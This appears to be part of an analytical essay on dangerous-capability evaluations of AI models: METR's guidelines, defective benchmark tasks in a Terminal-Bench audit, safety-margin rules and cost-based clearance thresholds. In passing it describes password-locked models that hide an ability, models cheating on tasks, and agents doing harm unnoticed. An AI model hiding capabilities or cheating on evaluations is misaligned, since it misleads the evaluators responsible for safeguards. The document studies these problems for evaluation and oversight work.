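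The evaluators may not use their discretion to lower the total, so much of the rest of the procedure makes that discretion visible to others. They read every run that fell short of the best score and write down why it did, so a third party can check the explanation against the record. They test the whole procedure on a reference model, and perhaps on a "password-locked" one, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that the safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score.

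Some of METR's warning signs would expose defective tasks before anyone reads a run. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task suggest that the environment sometimes crashes or that the instructions are ambiguous. Low scores on easy tasks suggest a problem with the set-up.

The boundary between a bug and a tradeoff is not always clear. If a browsing tool garbles a web page and the repair would only help with that page, METR wants evaluators to treat the failure as underperformance by the agent, even though it looks like a bug. In its guide to testing autonomy, METR also warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that its categories of failure behave as it expected.

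### When METR declined to state an upper bound

Later in 2024, METR tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on tasks in autonomy and AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated. METR still said it could not confidently place an upper bound on the models' capabilities, though a developer could easily have built an inability argument on the test results.

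The models' reasoning and planning looked strong, and a little work on the agent's software had raised their scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable. However, a METR researcher later explained that METR defines these "spurious" failures broadly, and estimated that with earlier models a small effort would fix about half of them. If half of the 60 failures in the running case were spurious and a small effort fixed half of those, the model would still gain 15 passes, raising its score from 40% to 55%.

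METR's practice in 2025 was less strict than its guidelines. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR left the seven problematic tasks in its main estimate and separately reported the effect of dropping them. Following the guidelines would have meant repairing those tasks or counting the failures as successes.

METR added caution at a later step. It took many random samples of its data, projected OpenAI's rate of progress forward from each one, and allowed for the possibility that the company was already using similar models internally. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that a model at 20 hours could still neither speed up AI research tenfold nor survive independently of people, the two main dangers it considered. The main estimate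 was 2 hours 42 minutes, less than a seventh of 20 hours, so a 28% error from broken tasks made little difference.

By June 2026 most of this gap had disappeared. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the upper end was twice the 20-hour figure. METR (2026) also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats. If so, evaluators can change the estimate without changing the model. Since May, METR has labelled all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It publishes a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate.

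The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Capability tests are only part of what METR now recommends. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, whether the developer's agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is accelerating the developer's research.

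### Rules at the companies and in the EU

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a "cannot rule out" standard, which amounts to the cost-based rule without a number. The developer adds safeguards if it can't show the model is below the threshold, even if nobody has shown it is above. In 2025, as AI Lab Watch recounts, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, but judged the smaller Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold and not to need the stronger protections. OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra in 2026, when it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability.

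Without a number, outsiders can't tell when the standard applies. In 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its High threshold, but concluded that they were not there yet. Anyone who used a 5% limit would find it hard to clear a model on the cusp. Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 raises the same difficulty, since the company called it a much less clear judgement than earlier ones. That decision could be right, but readers can't judge it without knowing how much doubt Anthropic is willing to accept.

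Anthropic once planned to count a task in its tests of AI research ability as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that passes 10% of the time could probably be improved easily. AI Lab Watch found that Anthropic and OpenAI were later giving models just one attempt at such tasks. Google DeepMind's reported score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result with several attempts. However, a model will fail an unsolvable task no matter how many attempts it gets.

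Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, builds the margin into an alert threshold. The company sets this threshold so that a model triggers it before reaching a critical capability level. The gap allows for progress before the next round of tests. It will also absorb some measurement error, but a gap sized only for progress will be too small if a tenth of the tasks are also broken.

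Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty in the risk assessment itself. The code's examples are weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Defective tasks would also count, though the code does not list them among its examples.

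Of these rules, only METR's 2024 guidelines, which METR never made binding, cover what an evaluator should do with a failure that the task itself caused.

### Checking the tasks before drawing the conclusion

A developer who wants to rely on failed tasks as evidence that a model lacks a capability can check the tasks for defects, starting with the check that takes the least work. The best recent example of most of the steps is an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks, though people and AI models had reviewed the benchmark extensively before its release. The repaired set is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

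The first step is to require a known solution that passes in the environment the model will use. In the Terminal-Bench audit, a program rebuilt each task and ran the reference solution. This check was most useful for drift, where a task stops working after release because a software package, website or other outside resource has changed. Twelve of the 28 tasks had drifted. AI auditors were bad at recognising drift, and the less expensive ones had agreement scores between 0.21 and 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But drift always broke the reference solution, so rerunning the solution caught it.

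It is not enough for the reference solution to have passed last year or on a machine with higher limits. Systems for running the tasks differ in how they enforce memory limits and network access. In eight of the 28 tasks, the environment or its resources were at fault, and in some of these the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits until the solution and the grader had at least one and a half times what they needed.

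For some dangerous capabilities, nobody knows a solution to the test task, or nobody wants to write one down. A reference model known to have the capability, or a human expert who completes the task with the same tools, can take the place of a written solution. If neither is available, the developer should not count a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the capability.

The next step is to read the failed runs, because a task can accept one working solution and still reject other valid ones. The most common fault in Terminal-Bench 2.0 was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader, which occurred in 16 of the 28 tasks. In one, query-optimize, the grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, but the instructions did not mention this. Agents had often produced valid solutions to such tasks. After repairs focused on the grader, pass rates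 on five tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%, and those five accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

Failed runs also show whether the model was still working when the test stopped. Even on the repaired benchmark, more than half of failed runs ended because time ran out. The share was 68% with one company's agent software and 18% with another's. Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the original time limit, which closed a 20-point gap between two sets of agent software running GPT-5.4. The slower software had made the model look less capable than it was. But many tasks remained unsolved once timeouts had almost disappeared, and those failures are much better evidence of inability.

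The auditor should check most carefully when a model's score is near the threshold. Suppose the threshold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were 50%. A model that scored 15% could not have reached it even by passing all 28 repaired tasks, which make up 31% of the benchmark, but a model that scored 40% might have. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line to the results of 19 agents, on which a score of 40% on the old version corresponds to about 44% on the new one, still below the threshold. But individual scores moved by as much as 12 points, and a rise that large would take the model over the threshold. Because the line gives only an average correction, the auditor has to look at this model's own failures.

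A score of zero is as far below the threshold as a score can be, but it needs just as much attention because a suite-wide fault produces the same score. Faults in shared software do occur. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their method on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection then still in development, a manual review found two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 of the tasks.

How many defective tasks a developer can tolerate depends on where the threshold lies. According to METR (2026), measuring the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and the estimated length would be zero for every model. A developer that set its danger threshold at 99% reliability on such a test would therefore clear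 every model.

After the audit, the developer should publish the defect rate and explain how it found the defects, because an auditor who misses half of them will report too low a rate. Buchanan and colleagues report that 57.1% of their method's flags matched tasks that were eventually repaired, and that it caught 71.4% of the repaired tasks. That works out at 20 tasks caught, eight missed and 15 flags that did not lead to a repair. These figures are probably too high, because the method had helped to produce the list of repairs. The Harbor-Index trial is a fairer test because people reviewed all 34 tasks, including those the method had passed. They confirmed 12 of its 14 flags but also found defects it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave different verdicts on the same work.

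Publication also helps others judge the repairs. Some proposed fixes for Terminal-Bench only loosened the grader enough to remove the complaint. In the audit, AI agents could propose changes but not make them. The benchmark's maintainers approved each change, and all the changes are on public record. A developer can't publish the tasks in a bioweapons test, but it can publish how many it checked, how many were faulty, whether the faults raised or lowered scores, and who approved the repairs.

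If the defect rate is unknown, the developer should not conclude that the model is below the threshold. It need not say that the model is dangerous either. It can still publish the score, as METR did for o1-preview, and rest the safety case on safeguards. Government testers already report results without concluding that a model is safe. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1, they called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned readers not to take them as a sign that any system was safe or suitable for release.

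### Upward bias and too many alarms

Reading only the failed runs biases the corrected score upwards, as METR acknowledged about its own check. This is tolerable when the score serves as an upper bound, because overstating the model's capability is the safer error. If the biased score is still low enough to clear the model, the developer doesn't need to correct the bias. Otherwise, the developer can audit the passed runs before accepting the result.

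The bias does more damage in a ranking, especially if auditors check some models' failures more thoroughly than others'. The repairs to Terminal-Bench loosened some tasks and made others stricter. The order of the 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but individual agents moved by up to three places. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents seldom solve in any version, and the two weakest agents did slightly worse on the new version. A developer that argues a new model is no more capable than an old one is relying on a ranking, so it needs to rerun both models on the repaired tasks and audit passes as well as failures.

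A more serious objection, and a correct one, is that a cautious rule will mostly produce false alarms. About 92% of the models a developer declines to clear at a doubt of 7.9% are below the threshold, so the developer would hold back about 12 harmless models for each dangerous one. That could lead people to discount its warnings. Delay also does harm, for example to people who would have used a cyber-capable model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

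The cost-based rule can account for these harms by including them in C_alarm. If the loss of trust doubles the cost of a false alarm, a ratio of 19 falls to 9.5 and the limit rises from 5% to 9.5%, so the developer could clear the model at 7.9%. This kind of caution is therefore not automatically right, and a developer who ignores the cost of false alarms misapplies the rule.

The developer can also match its response to the level of doubt, because extra monitoring is much less of a burden than a ban on release and is justified at a much lower probability of danger. If a miss is 99 times as bad as needless monitoring but only nine times as bad as a needless ban, monitoring is justified above 1% and a ban above 10%. At 7.9%, the developer should add the monitoring and release the model. It should also describe the decision accurately by saying "We have not been able to show that this model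 is below the threshold." That claim will usually hold up against later evidence, whereas "this model is dangerous" would be wrong 12 times out of 13.

When doubts about a result come from the test itself, repairing the test is better than changing the cost ratio. Repair reduces false alarms without increasing misses, which changing the ratio cannot do.

### Who sets the ratio

No agreed estimate exists of the harm from missing a dangerous capability. Estimates of the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease differ by factors of many thousands, and the harm also depends on how the model is released. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Someone who distrusts all these estimates might conclude that a decision rule based on them is useless.

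The developer can report the break-even ratio, at which its decision would change, instead of choosing a ratio itself. With a doubt of 2.1%, clearing the model is right as long as a miss is less than about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. With a doubt of 7.9%, the limit is about 12 times. Readers whose estimates of the true ratio differ by a factor of ten may still all put it above 12, and in the second case they would then agree not to clear the model. If the break-even ratio falls in the middle of the range that reasonable people defend, the rule doesn't settle the decision, and the developer should say so.

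The developer is also a poor choice to set the ratio alone, because it bears most of the cost of a false alarm while the public bears most of the cost of a miss. If a miss costs society 19 times as much as a false alarm but the developer would bear only a tenth of that, the developer's own ratio is 1.9. It would then be in the developer's interest to clear any model with less than a 34% chance of having the dangerous capability. This is a strong reason for a regulator to set the ratio, or at least for the developer to commit to one publicly before the results come in.

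Company reports in 2025 fell far short of that. AI Lab Watch's main complaint was that companies usually do not explain why a result indicates safety or what result would change their minds. OpenAI reported that its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or substantially beat the experts on the other three, but did not explain why it thought the dangerous ability was absent. Anthropic had said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one of its biology tests was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic did not mention this and stated only that they were below the threshold on that test. Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2 in November 2026 shows that the problem persists.

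AI Lab Watch also doubted that test results would change companies' safeguards or releases much in practice. OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is evidence that they sometimes can. But those results were alarmingly high, and a falsely reassuring result gives a company no such reason to stop, so checking the failed tasks has to be a condition of clearing the model from the start.
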